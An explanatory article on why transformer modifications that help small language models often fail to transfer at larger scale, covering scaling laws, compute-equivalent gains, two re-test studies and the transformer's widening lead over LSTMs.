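# Why architectural improvements found at small scale often fail to transfer to large scale

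## How an architecture's advantage is measured across scales

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the way its layers connect. Nearly all of today's large language models use some version of the transformer architecture, and researchers keep proposing changes to it. They test a change on small models first because nobody can afford to repeat the largest training runs. Many changes that help a small model help a large one less, have no effect, or make it worse, while a few help more as models get larger. Comparing these cases requires measuring an architecture's advantage at one size and then tracking how it changes as size increases.

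### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A small research model has a few million parameters, while large commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. To train the model, a computer compares its predictions on a batch of text with the tokens that actually came next, calculates which change to each parameter would have made those tokens more probable, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this for many thousands of batches.

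Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is roughly C = 6·N·D. Each parameter requires about two operations per token to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

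Frontier scale, the training compute of the largest models of the day, is far above that. The first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Parekh's *AI* (2026) cites a New York Times count of about 1.8 × 10^19 operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Leading models can use less compute than that. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26.

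Researchers usually measure a model's quality by its validation loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it never saw in training. The loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as an effective number of equally likely choices, in this case ten. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and published OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes these figures as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all on one fixed dataset from OpenAI's codebase. The losses of two architectures are comparable only on the same text, split into the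 same tokens, because some text is easier to predict than other text and splitting it differently changes what counts as one prediction.

Downstream evaluation directly tests what users care about, a model's ability to do tasks such as question answering, but it is awkward for comparing small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. They compare architectures by loss instead, relying on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their architecture. This is an empirical pattern, and a new architecture could break it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting a model's strength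 after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss does not reflect the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows.

Hyperparameters and chance also affect the loss, though neither is part of the architecture. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each correction). Many comparisons use a shared recipe, one fixed set of data, code and hyperparameters for every design. This keeps other differences out, but the recipe often comes from years of work on the old design and may not suit the new one. Poor tuning can also distort the apparent effect of scale. Chance enters through the random seed, which fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different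 losses, and this variation is called the noise floor. If the difference between two architectures is smaller than the noise floor, it isn't evidence for either one until researchers repeat the runs.

### The transformer and the LSTM

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, then multiplies each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The larger the product, the more of the corresponding value goes into the current token's vector. A pronoun's vector can therefore take in information directly from the noun it refers to, however many words separate them. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms each vector separately. A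 residual connection adds each part's input to its output, and normalization steps keep the numbers in a workable range. During training, the hardware can process all positions in a text at once, which suits modern chips well, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, was a standard choice for language before that. It processes text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each step, three gates, which are small learned functions with outputs between 0 and 1, regulate this memory. The new memory is the old memory times the forget gate, plus the new material times the input gate. The output gate sets how much of the memory feeds into the prediction. Information from 500 tokens back has to remain in memory through 500 of these updates to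 affect the prediction. Each step also requires the result of the step before, so the hardware cannot process the whole text in parallel.

An inductive bias is an assumption about the data that is built into an architecture. The LSTM has a strong one, which is that a fixed-size running summary is enough to represent the past. The transformer has a weaker bias about which earlier tokens matter, so it has to learn more of this from data.

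### Why researchers test on small models

If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a one-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP a chip delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. With the paper's chip, Nvidia's H800, at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, both within the ranges it assumes, a run of 10^19 FLOP costs about $22 and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $22 million. Epoch AI's estimates, charted up to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, put the most expensive training run at hundreds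 of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

Nobody trains two models at that price to see which architecture is better. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says experiments are meant to make sure the algorithm is right before committing to the large run. Together, these experiments are also expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research.

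### Scaling laws

What makes small tests informative at all is that loss falls smoothly with compute. Researchers train a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size, and fit a formula to the best losses:

L(C) = E + a·C^(-b)

Such a formula is called a scaling law. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. More compute can reduce the rest, a·C^(-b), and the scaling exponent b sets how fast it falls.

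The formula applies to runs that divide their compute well between parameters and tokens. It comes from a law with two variables, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which loss falls separately with parameters (N) and tokens (D). On a fixed budget, a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens, so there is a best split between the two. Substituting that split into the law gives a power law in compute alone, with b = αβ/(α + β). The best-known fit, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes b about 0.154.

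*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 and an irreducible loss E of 1.9 for a modern transformer, based on families of small models trained on web text. With that exponent, doubling the compute removes only about 6 percent of the reducible loss. If the curve is extended to larger scales, a doubling lowers the loss by about 0.09 at 10^19 FLOP but by only about 0.025 at 10^25. An architecture worth exactly a doubling of compute at both scales would therefore have a much smaller lead in loss at the larger one. Because a narrowing gap in loss doesn't by itself show that an advantage is fading, there is good reason to measure the advantage in compute.

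### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Earlier work usually treated it as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of scale, f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C, so if f(C) is 2, the new method needs half the compute.

When both methods follow scaling laws with the same E, the function follows from the definition. Set the two losses equal and E cancels:

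a_new·(C/f)^(-b_new) = a_old·C^(-b_old)

Raising both sides to the power -1/b_new gives C/f on the left, and solving for f yields

f(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/b_new) · C^(1 - b_old/b_new)

The first factor does not depend on compute. The second does, unless the exponents are equal, in which case its power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the power is positive and the gain grows with compute; if it has the smaller one, the gain shrinks. An Epoch AI essay on software progress illustrates this with a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, where a constant gain shifts the whole line sideways and a gain that depends on scale changes its slope.

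A single small experiment measures f at only one point. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions attained. A newer activation function (the nonlinear operation inside the feed-forward network) gave a 1.17-fold gain. Such gains hold only relative to a baseline, and they do not simply multiply. Multiplying the separate gains of four components predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but when the researchers changed all four at once, the gain was 1.33.

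The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress at all. The same researchers considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series' extrapolated efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold throughout, a growth rate of zero.

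### How a small difference in exponents adds up

Suppose a researcher tests two new architectures at 10^19 FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-1. The first matches a baseline trained with twice as much compute, but its exponent is 5 percent smaller than the baseline's. The second has no advantage at this scale, but its exponent is 10 percent larger. As compute grows from C0 to C, the gain is multiplied by (C/C0)^(1 - b_old/b_new), where b_old is the baseline's exponent and b_new is the new architecture's. The power in this formula is 1 - 1/0.95, or about -0.053, for the first architecture and 1 - 1/1.1, or about 0.091, for the second.

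| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain of the first architecture | Gain of the second architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^21 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 10^23 | 1.23 | 2.31 |
| 10^25 | 0.97 | 3.51 |

The first architecture falls behind the baseline at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and is slightly worse at 10^25, which is still only about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. At 10^25 FLOP, the baseline would need three and a half times as much compute to match the second architecture. A team that tested both architectures at up to 10^21 FLOP, a hundred times the original compute budget, would still have wrongly ranked the first slightly ahead of the second.

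Differences of this size are hard to see in practice. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 to a modern transformer and 0.089 to one with several older components, and reasonably called them near-identical. By the formula above, the modern version's gain would still grow by a factor of about 1.8 between 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP.

The shared E is also an assumption, which Gundlach and colleagues justify by treating irreducible loss as a property of the text, the same for every model. But E can't be observed directly, and the estimates they collect for various web datasets range from 1.68 to 2.01. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 small runs each, the fits agreed near the data but diverged widely beyond it, because a distant extrapolation depends mostly on the estimate of E. If one method did level off at a higher loss than the other,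 it could never reach some of the losses the other can, and the compute-equivalent gain would be undefined at those losses.

### What can happen to a gain as models grow

Sometimes the gain reported at small scale was never real. The new design won in its inventors' code because of a lucky seed, more careful tuning or some quirk of the setup, and another team that implements it in a different codebase finds no gain, even at the original size. Because this failure doesn't depend on scale, repeating the test at the same size with other code and other seeds is a better way to detect it than a larger run, and takes less compute.

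If a gain is constant, or scale-invariant, the result of a small test also holds for the large model. Gundlach and colleagues classify most of the components they tested as scale-invariant, at least over the small range they could cover. Measuring a scale-dependent gain requires a model ladder, because a single size can't show how the gain changes. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes over many neighbouring ones. A shrinking gain may still be worth having at frontier scale if it started large enough or shrinks slowly. A growing gain is easy to undervalue because it is smallest at the scale of the test.

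If the trend in the gain crosses 1 in either direction, one method overtakes the other at that scale, which is called the crossover. For the first architecture in the table, the trend falls below 1. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the baseline in small models but better in large ones. A laboratory would miss these methods if it dropped everything that did worse than the baseline in small tests.

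Training can also become unstable at some model size, when the weight updates become too large or the values inside the network grow out of control. The loss then jumps and may not recover. Scaling laws describe only runs that train properly, so a smooth curve fitted to smaller models can give no warning of this failure. The failure also doesn't prove that the architecture uses compute less efficiently, because a lower learning rate or an extra normalization step may fix the run. The team then has to measure again whether the original gain remains.

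## Two controlled re-tests of published transformer modifications

Teams at Google in 2021 and Tencent in 2026 each reimplemented many published transformer modifications in their own code to see which gains would reappear. Both found that most modifications did not beat an ordinary transformer. The Google study tested essentially one model size, so it shows whether gains can be reproduced but not whether they transfer to larger models. The Tencent study also re-tested some modifications at a second, somewhat larger size, where most of the gains held up but one promising design stopped training altogether.

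### The 2021 study: one codebase, one size

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why. They re-implemented more than 40 modifications in the codebase behind Google's T5 model and compared each with a 223-million-parameter baseline. The baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another generates the output.

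Every variant trained on the same web text for 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens, about 34 billion tokens in all. The team kept the hyperparameters almost the same, with a few exceptions, such as a different optimizer for two initialization schemes that worked better with it. Where a modification changed the model's size, they adjusted the model to keep either the parameter count or the number of operations close to the baseline's. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and trained separate models to translate English into German. To estimate the variation between runs, they ran each variant five times for the first eighth of pretraining. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

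At the end of pretraining, 15 of the 51 variants in the main results had a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, in one case by only 0.004. Five of the 15 are versions of the gated linear unit, in which the feed-forward network multiplies two transformations of a token's vector together. The best of these, SwiGLU, reached 1.789 without slowing training. RMS normalization, a simpler way of keeping the numbers in range, reached 1.821 and made training about 5 percent faster. A mixture-of-experts model reached the lowest loss, 1.758, with 1.1 billion parameters but about as many operations as the baseline.

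More elaborate redesigns mostly did badly. Dynamic convolution, which replaces attention with a learned filter over nearby tokens, ended with a loss of 2.047. Transparent attention, which adds connections between layers, came within 0.04 of the baseline's loss but scored 54 on the language understanding tests, compared with 72 for the baseline.

The modifications that helped generally either made small changes, increased the parameter count or computation time, or came from the codebase the team used for the tests. Mixture-of-experts models and the Synthesizer, which replaces or supplements the comparison of queries and keys, both originated in that codebase. Successes would cluster there if gains depended on implementation details, but also if the codebase's users simply had better ideas.

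Narang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a modification's gain depends on the rest of the model when they repeated the comparison with a baseline that represented word order differently. Sharing one matrix between the decoder's input and output tokens lowered the final loss by 0.011 in the first comparison but raised it by 0.006 in the second. Both differences are tiny, but they have opposite signs at the same model size.

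Fixed hyperparameters may have handicapped some designs, so the team tried tuning one of them, the Universal Transformer. It applies the same layer repeatedly, and its inventors had reported better results than an ordinary transformer. With the standard settings, its loss was 2.40 after the first eighth of training. The team tried 25 other configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning rate schedule and the width of the model, among other things. Of these, 23 did no better than the untuned version. The best reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182, and it did so by cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model, which leaves little of the original idea. Tuning still closed about 60 percent of the gap, and nobody knows how much it would have helped the other designs.

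Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for their results. They thought it unlikely that their codebase was too unusual, since one of the transformer's inventors had written its transformer implementation and other teams had set records with it. They also thought it unlikely that their tasks were unrepresentative. On tuning, they argued that a truly useful improvement should not depend much on hyperparameters, and that if it did, more of the designs would have happened to work well with the default settings. To look for mistakes in their code, they wrote to the developers of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct. They favoured the fifth explanation, that modifications often do not transfer from one implementation or application to another.

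They therefore asked anyone proposing a modification to test it in several unrelated codebases and on a wide variety of tasks. They also recommended keeping hyperparameters fixed as far as possible, or at least measuring how sensitive the modification is to them, and reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs.

This study does not show that gains fade as models grow, because a design that failed at 223 million parameters may have failed in the new codebase at any size. If anything, the small changes that helped also worked in larger models. The Tencent team's billion-parameter baseline, five years later, used both SwiGLU and RMS normalization.

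### The 2026 study at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test on mostly newer modifications. They count 20, including the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, ten change attention, three the feed-forward network, two the normalization steps and four the residual connections. They chose designs with a published test at half a billion parameters or more, and aimed to cover the same kinds of component as the Google study. The sample is not random, and they limit their conclusions to it.

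The baseline resembles Meta's Llama 2, with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters. Every design was trained on the same 23 billion tokens of English with the same optimizer, learning rate and initialization, and no design was tuned separately. Training each model took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6·N·D rule. Compute per training step was within 0.13 percent of the baseline's.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the designs by their average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. To measure random variation between runs, they trained the baseline with three different seeds and got averages of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They divided each design's difference from the baseline by this standard deviation to get a z-score, and treated any z-score above 2 or below -2 as a nominal effect.

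Six designs passed that mark on the positive side:

- Softpick (+0.93 points) is a form of attention that gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero.
- HybridNorm (+0.67) places the normalization steps differently.
- QK-Norm (+0.53) normalizes queries and keys before comparing them.
- Sandwich Norm (+0.51) normalizes both before and after each part of a layer.
- ReLU² (+0.49) is a simpler activation function.
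- Selective Attention (+0.45) reduces the weight of distracting tokens.

Another six scored nominally below the baseline, by half a point to 16 points, and the remaining seven differed from it by no more than the noise.

### Correcting for multiple tests

A design with no effect still has a 5 percent chance of passing a test at the 5 percent level, so if none of the 19 designs tested had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 - 0.95^19, or 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Softpick and HybridNorm still pass, as do the five largest losses. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient because it only limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. Under it, QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² also pass. The number of improvements is therefore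 two or five, depending on how strictly one limits false positives.

The z-scores overstate the evidence for even the two surviving modifications. The calculation treats the standard deviation as known, but it was estimated from only three runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. HybridNorm had a single run at this size, and a t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, gives its lead a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction for the number of tests. Softpick had three runs, and Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0053 from a t-test. Multiplying that by 19 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.10, which also misses the usual threshold. According to the paper's main text, the seeds changed both the starting values and the order of the training text, but according to an appendix, the order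 was fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor leaves out the variation caused by that order.

The opposite error is also possible, since a gain can be too small for this test to detect and still be worth having. A single run needs a lead of about 0.63 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold. The baseline's score rose by 1.6 points when the team trained it with 2.5 times as many parameters on the same number of tokens. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, 0.63 points is worth about 1.4 times the compute, though this conversion is rough because it rests on one run at the larger size. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.17-fold compute gain for a newer activation function, which would add less than 0.3 points here and look like noise. The finding that most modifications do not transfer is therefore much stronger evidence against large gains at this size than against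 small ones, which would matter to a lab that combines many small gains.

### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 configurations at three billion parameters, again on 23 billion tokens and without retuning. Ten runs finished, covering the baseline, seven designs that had beaten it at 1.2 billion parameters, and two that had scored far below it. All seven beat the baseline again, and the other two again did poorly.

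| Modification | Lead at 1.2 billion (points) | Lead at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| QK-Norm | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Selective Attention | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Softpick | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| ReLU² | 0.5 | 0.9 |

None of the seven leads shrank at three billion parameters, and their average more than doubled, from 0.5 to 1.2 points, which counts against the idea that gains simply shrink with scale. However, the seven comparisons at that size are not independent, because they all use the same single baseline run. If that run happened to be half a point worse than usual, all seven leads are half a point too large, and most of the apparent growth is due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the leads entirely. If seeds matter about as much at this size as at the smaller one, even ReLU²'s lead is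 three times the typical difference between two runs.

The models also span a narrow range of compute. The larger ones used roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 2.5 times as much as the smaller ones, while GPT-6 Astra used some two million times more than the larger ones. Over that 2.5-fold range, an architecture with a scaling exponent 5 percent smaller than the baseline's would lose only about 5 percent of its compute-equivalent gain, far too little to notice here. The larger models also trained on less text per parameter, fewer than 8 tokens compared with about 19 for the smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

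The order of the seven designs changed a great deal between 1.2 billion and three billion parameters. QK-Norm combined with GeGLU, a gated unit similar to SwiGLU, was indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size but came first at the larger one. Softpick fell from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of -0.27 between the two orders, where 1 would mean the same order and -1 the reverse. Their published scores give -0.43, but with only seven designs neither figure differs significantly from zero. Six of the seven scored within 0.3 points of each other at the smaller size, so their order there was mostly chance and the change is not very surprising. Still, a lab that carried forward only the statistically significant winners would have dropped the design that later scored highest.

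### HybridNorm's breakdown

Three of the 13 configurations diverged, meaning the numbers inside the network grew until the computer could no longer represent them. Two of these, hyper-connections and a softmax variant called SSMax, had already scored well below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. The third, HybridNorm, was one of the two designs whose improvement had remained statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction.

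HybridNorm is an attempt to settle an old trade-off over where to put the normalization step. If x is the input to one part of a layer and F is what that part computes, the two standard arrangements are

pre-norm: x + F(Norm(x))

post-norm: Norm(x + F(x))

Pre-norm leaves a path on which x passes unchanged through the whole stack of layers. The corrections that training sends backwards through the network can use the same path, which keeps them from vanishing. Post-norm rescales everything at every layer, which can shrink the corrections towards nothing in a deep network. Post-norm is harder to train, but it often gives a better model when training succeeds. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of normalization within each layer to try to get both advantages.

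In the Tencent tests, this worked with 24 layers but failed in the larger model, which had 28. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model with three seeds, and it diverged at steps 2,800, 2,900 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked. Until shortly before it diverged, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters, matched that of the healthy baseline. Two of the seeds showed no visible warning at all. Three failures in such a narrow window are unlikely to be chance. The team attributes them to a known weakness of post-norm, in which the variance of the activations grows with depth. That explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it, for example by lowering the learning rate.

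The design that failed also differed slightly from the published one. The version Zhuo and colleagues recommend normalizes the queries, keys and values separately in attention. The Tencent team instead used ordinary pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward network, a combination that Zhuo and colleagues had tried and found slightly worse. The recommended version trained without trouble in a narrow model with 29 layers and 543 million parameters, where plain post-norm failed to converge, and in a 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Zhuo and colleagues did not train a larger ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) model, so it is still unknown whether their version would also fail at three billion parameters. The Tencent runs do show that a design can train well and lead at one size, then fail on every seed at 2.5 times that size with the same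 recipe.

### Two different functions called Softpick

Softpick was the only design to pass the Bonferroni correction and also finish at three billion parameters, and here too the tested version differs from the original. In ordinary attention, a function called softmax turns the match scores between a query and the keys into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced this with

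weight_i = max(e^(x_i) - 1, 0) / Σ_j |e^(x_j) - 1|

where x_i is the score of token i. Any token with a score of zero or less gets no weight, though a negative score still adds to the sum in the denominator. Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n from each, where n is the number of tokens, and set negative results to zero.

The difference could matter a lot in larger models. Zuhri and colleagues trained models with their own function, Softpick, at two sizes, and its results got worse relative to softmax at the larger size. At 340 million parameters, Softpick's training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's, and its benchmark scores were about equal. At 1.8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.12 higher, and its accuracy on an easy set of science questions was 68.6 percent, compared with 72.7 percent for softmax.

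One explanation from Zuhri and colleagues is that some attention heads, which each compute their own weights in parallel, go silent. With their function, a head outputs nothing when all its scores are negative. By the end of training, 9 percent of heads in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger one were silent for nearly every token. The Tencent version can't fail this way, because at least one softmax weight must be larger than 1/n unless all the weights are exactly equal. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the other function's failure. Zuhri and colleagues also note that they used the same hyperparameters as for softmax, and that the share of silent heads was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might help.

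### Why sigmoid attention lost 16 points

Sigmoid attention had the largest drop in accuracy in the Tencent study, averaging 32.2 percent against the baseline's 48.3. That is roughly what guessing would give, since most of the tasks are multiple-choice questions with two to four options. Yet its validation loss was only about 2 percent above the baseline's (2.547 against 2.489), so ranking the designs by loss would have placed it fairly close to the baseline.

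Softmax attention weights sum to one, so more weight on one token means less for the others, and a single token can receive nearly all of it. Sigmoid attention weights each token independently. Zhao and colleagues believe this spreads attention too thinly to pick out one particular earlier word. Their best evidence is that accuracy fell from 42 percent to almost zero on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage from the preceding text. Such a failure would barely change validation loss, which is an average over all tokens, because few tokens depend on finding one specific earlier word.

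LAMBADA is one of the 12 tasks, so it accounts for only 3.5 of the 16 points lost. Zhao and colleagues report a loss of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks, which adds at most another 7. That leaves about five points unexplained, so several tasks must have lost more than the text of the paper indicates.

The implementation may be partly responsible. Weights that don't have to sum to one can have a very large total in a long text. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, identified this as the main obstacle to training such models. One remedy they recommend is to subtract about log(n) from each score before the sigmoid function, where n is the length of the text. All weights then start out small, but a token that matches strongly can still get a weight close to one. They report that sigmoid attention with remedies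 of this kind matched softmax in language, vision and speech. Zhao and colleagues did not adjust the scores at the start of training and divided every weight by n. Their training texts were 1,024 tokens long, so no token could have a weight above 1/1,024.

Dividing by n might also have distorted the test results. Most test questions are much shorter than 1,024 tokens. If the code divides by the actual length of each text, attention would have produced far larger outputs during testing than at any time in training, while validation on full-length texts would have looked normal. SSMax, which also has the text length in its formula, is the only other design with such a mismatch between loss and accuracy. It lost 6 points of accuracy, although its validation loss was only 3 percent above the baseline's. The reported experiments don't rule this explanation out.

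Whatever the cause, these two designs are exceptions to the pattern that models with the same training data and similar loss have similar abilities. Zhao and colleagues conclude that anyone who changes how attention computes its output should test the model on tasks as well as measure its loss. In addition to the Google team's four recommendations, they recommend running the baseline with several seeds and checking that a design still trains at a larger size.

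### Whether a shared recipe is fair

Both studies used a shared recipe, which may have favoured the ordinary transformer. The HybridNorm experiments give a small but clear example of how this can happen. Zhuo and colleagues trained HybridNorm and pre-norm with several standard initializations, or ways of choosing the starting values. HybridNorm had worse perplexity than pre-norm (20.44 against 20.29) with the initialization that suited pre-norm best, but better perplexity (20.00 against 20.44) with the one that suited HybridNorm best. If both designs had to share one of these initializations, the choice would have determined which design won. In their main comparison, Zhuo and colleagues trained each design with the initialization that suited it best.

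LayerScale, which was 0.9 points worse than the baseline in the Tencent tests, may be another example. It multiplies the output of each part of a layer by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so the layers contribute almost nothing at first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these factors may not have had time to grow under their training recipe, and that LayerScale's inventors had tuned other settings to suit them.

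Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each design separately would bring back the problem they wanted to remove, since a design could then win because somebody worked harder on it. They also point out that QK-Norm and Softpick did well without special treatment. The first argument is sound, and poor tuning of the baseline has produced many false gains. The second shows only that some modifications are robust to the choice of recipe, and doesn't settle whether the shared recipe held the others back. A shared recipe measures a design's value as a drop-in replacement, which is what matters to a team that wants to swap a component without retuning everything else. It is a poor guide to how good a design could be after as much work as the transformer has had.

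Zhao and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They used one recipe and one English corpus, and they accept that a design whose training diverged might train successfully with other settings. Some of the designs that failed, such as hyper-connections and attention residuals, may help only in models larger than they could train. Four of the six nominal improvements at 1.2 billion parameters rest on a single run each, as does every score at three billion. They repeated the baseline on different hardware, but not the runs that diverged. The two baseline models had average scores of 48.21 and 48.20 percent, although their scores on individual tasks differed by up to 2.9 points.

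A fairer comparison would take a lot of compute. One run at 1.2 billion parameters occupied eight AI accelerators for about 16 hours. Giving each of the 19 designs the 25 configurations that Narang and colleagues tried for the Universal Transformer would take 475 runs, or about 61,000 accelerator-hours. That total excludes tuning the baseline equally hard and training any larger models.

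## The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs

The Google and Tencent re-tests covered too narrow a range of sizes to show much about how an architecture's advantage changes with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is the best-documented case of one that grows. Teams that compared the two at several sizes, in text and in speech, found that the transformer benefits more from extra compute. The size of its advantage at frontier scale is much less certain, because the estimates come from extending curves fitted to small LSTMs.

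### Why LSTMs fall behind

An LSTM layer with 1,024 units has a memory of 1,024 numbers, however many tokens it has processed. A transformer layer of the same width stores a key and a value for every token, so after 1,000 tokens it can draw on about two million numbers. The LSTM has to discard most details before the later text shows which of them matter, and it can't recover them afterwards.

A larger LSTM has more memory, but its memory grows more slowly than its parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) gives the parameter count of a layer with u units as 4u(2u + 1), or about 8u². Doubling the memory means doubling u, which takes about four times as many parameters and four times as much compute per token.

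The LSTM also trains slowly because it processes its input step by step, so a chip built to do thousands of multiplications at once is idle much of the time. The idle time makes training more expensive but doesn't add to the FLOP count, so a comparison in FLOP understates the transformer's practical advantage.

In an early experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. This fits the memory explanation, since there is little to remember near the start. Because the models were matched by parameters, the result does not give a compute-equivalent gain.

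Kaplan and colleagues also tracked a transformer's loss at each position during training and found that the model learned short-range patterns first and longer-range ones only later. This suggests why the gap might widen with scale. A small or briefly trained model gets most of its improvement from the last few words, which an LSTM can handle well. As models get better, more of what is left to learn probably depends on text further back.

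### The gap in compute

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap in terms of compute. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on 128-token passages of web text. Their LSTM was plain, with a single layer and most settings taken from a strong 2017 recipe. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of 11 sizes, then used the results to predict a good learning rate for every model. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

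The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Their irreducible loss was 1.9. Extending the curves to the compute of the largest models of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a 77-fold gap.

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its scaling exponent is 0.093, compared with the LSTM's 0.067. The formula for compute-equivalent gain raises the LSTM's compute to the power 1 - 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so the transformer's gain almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

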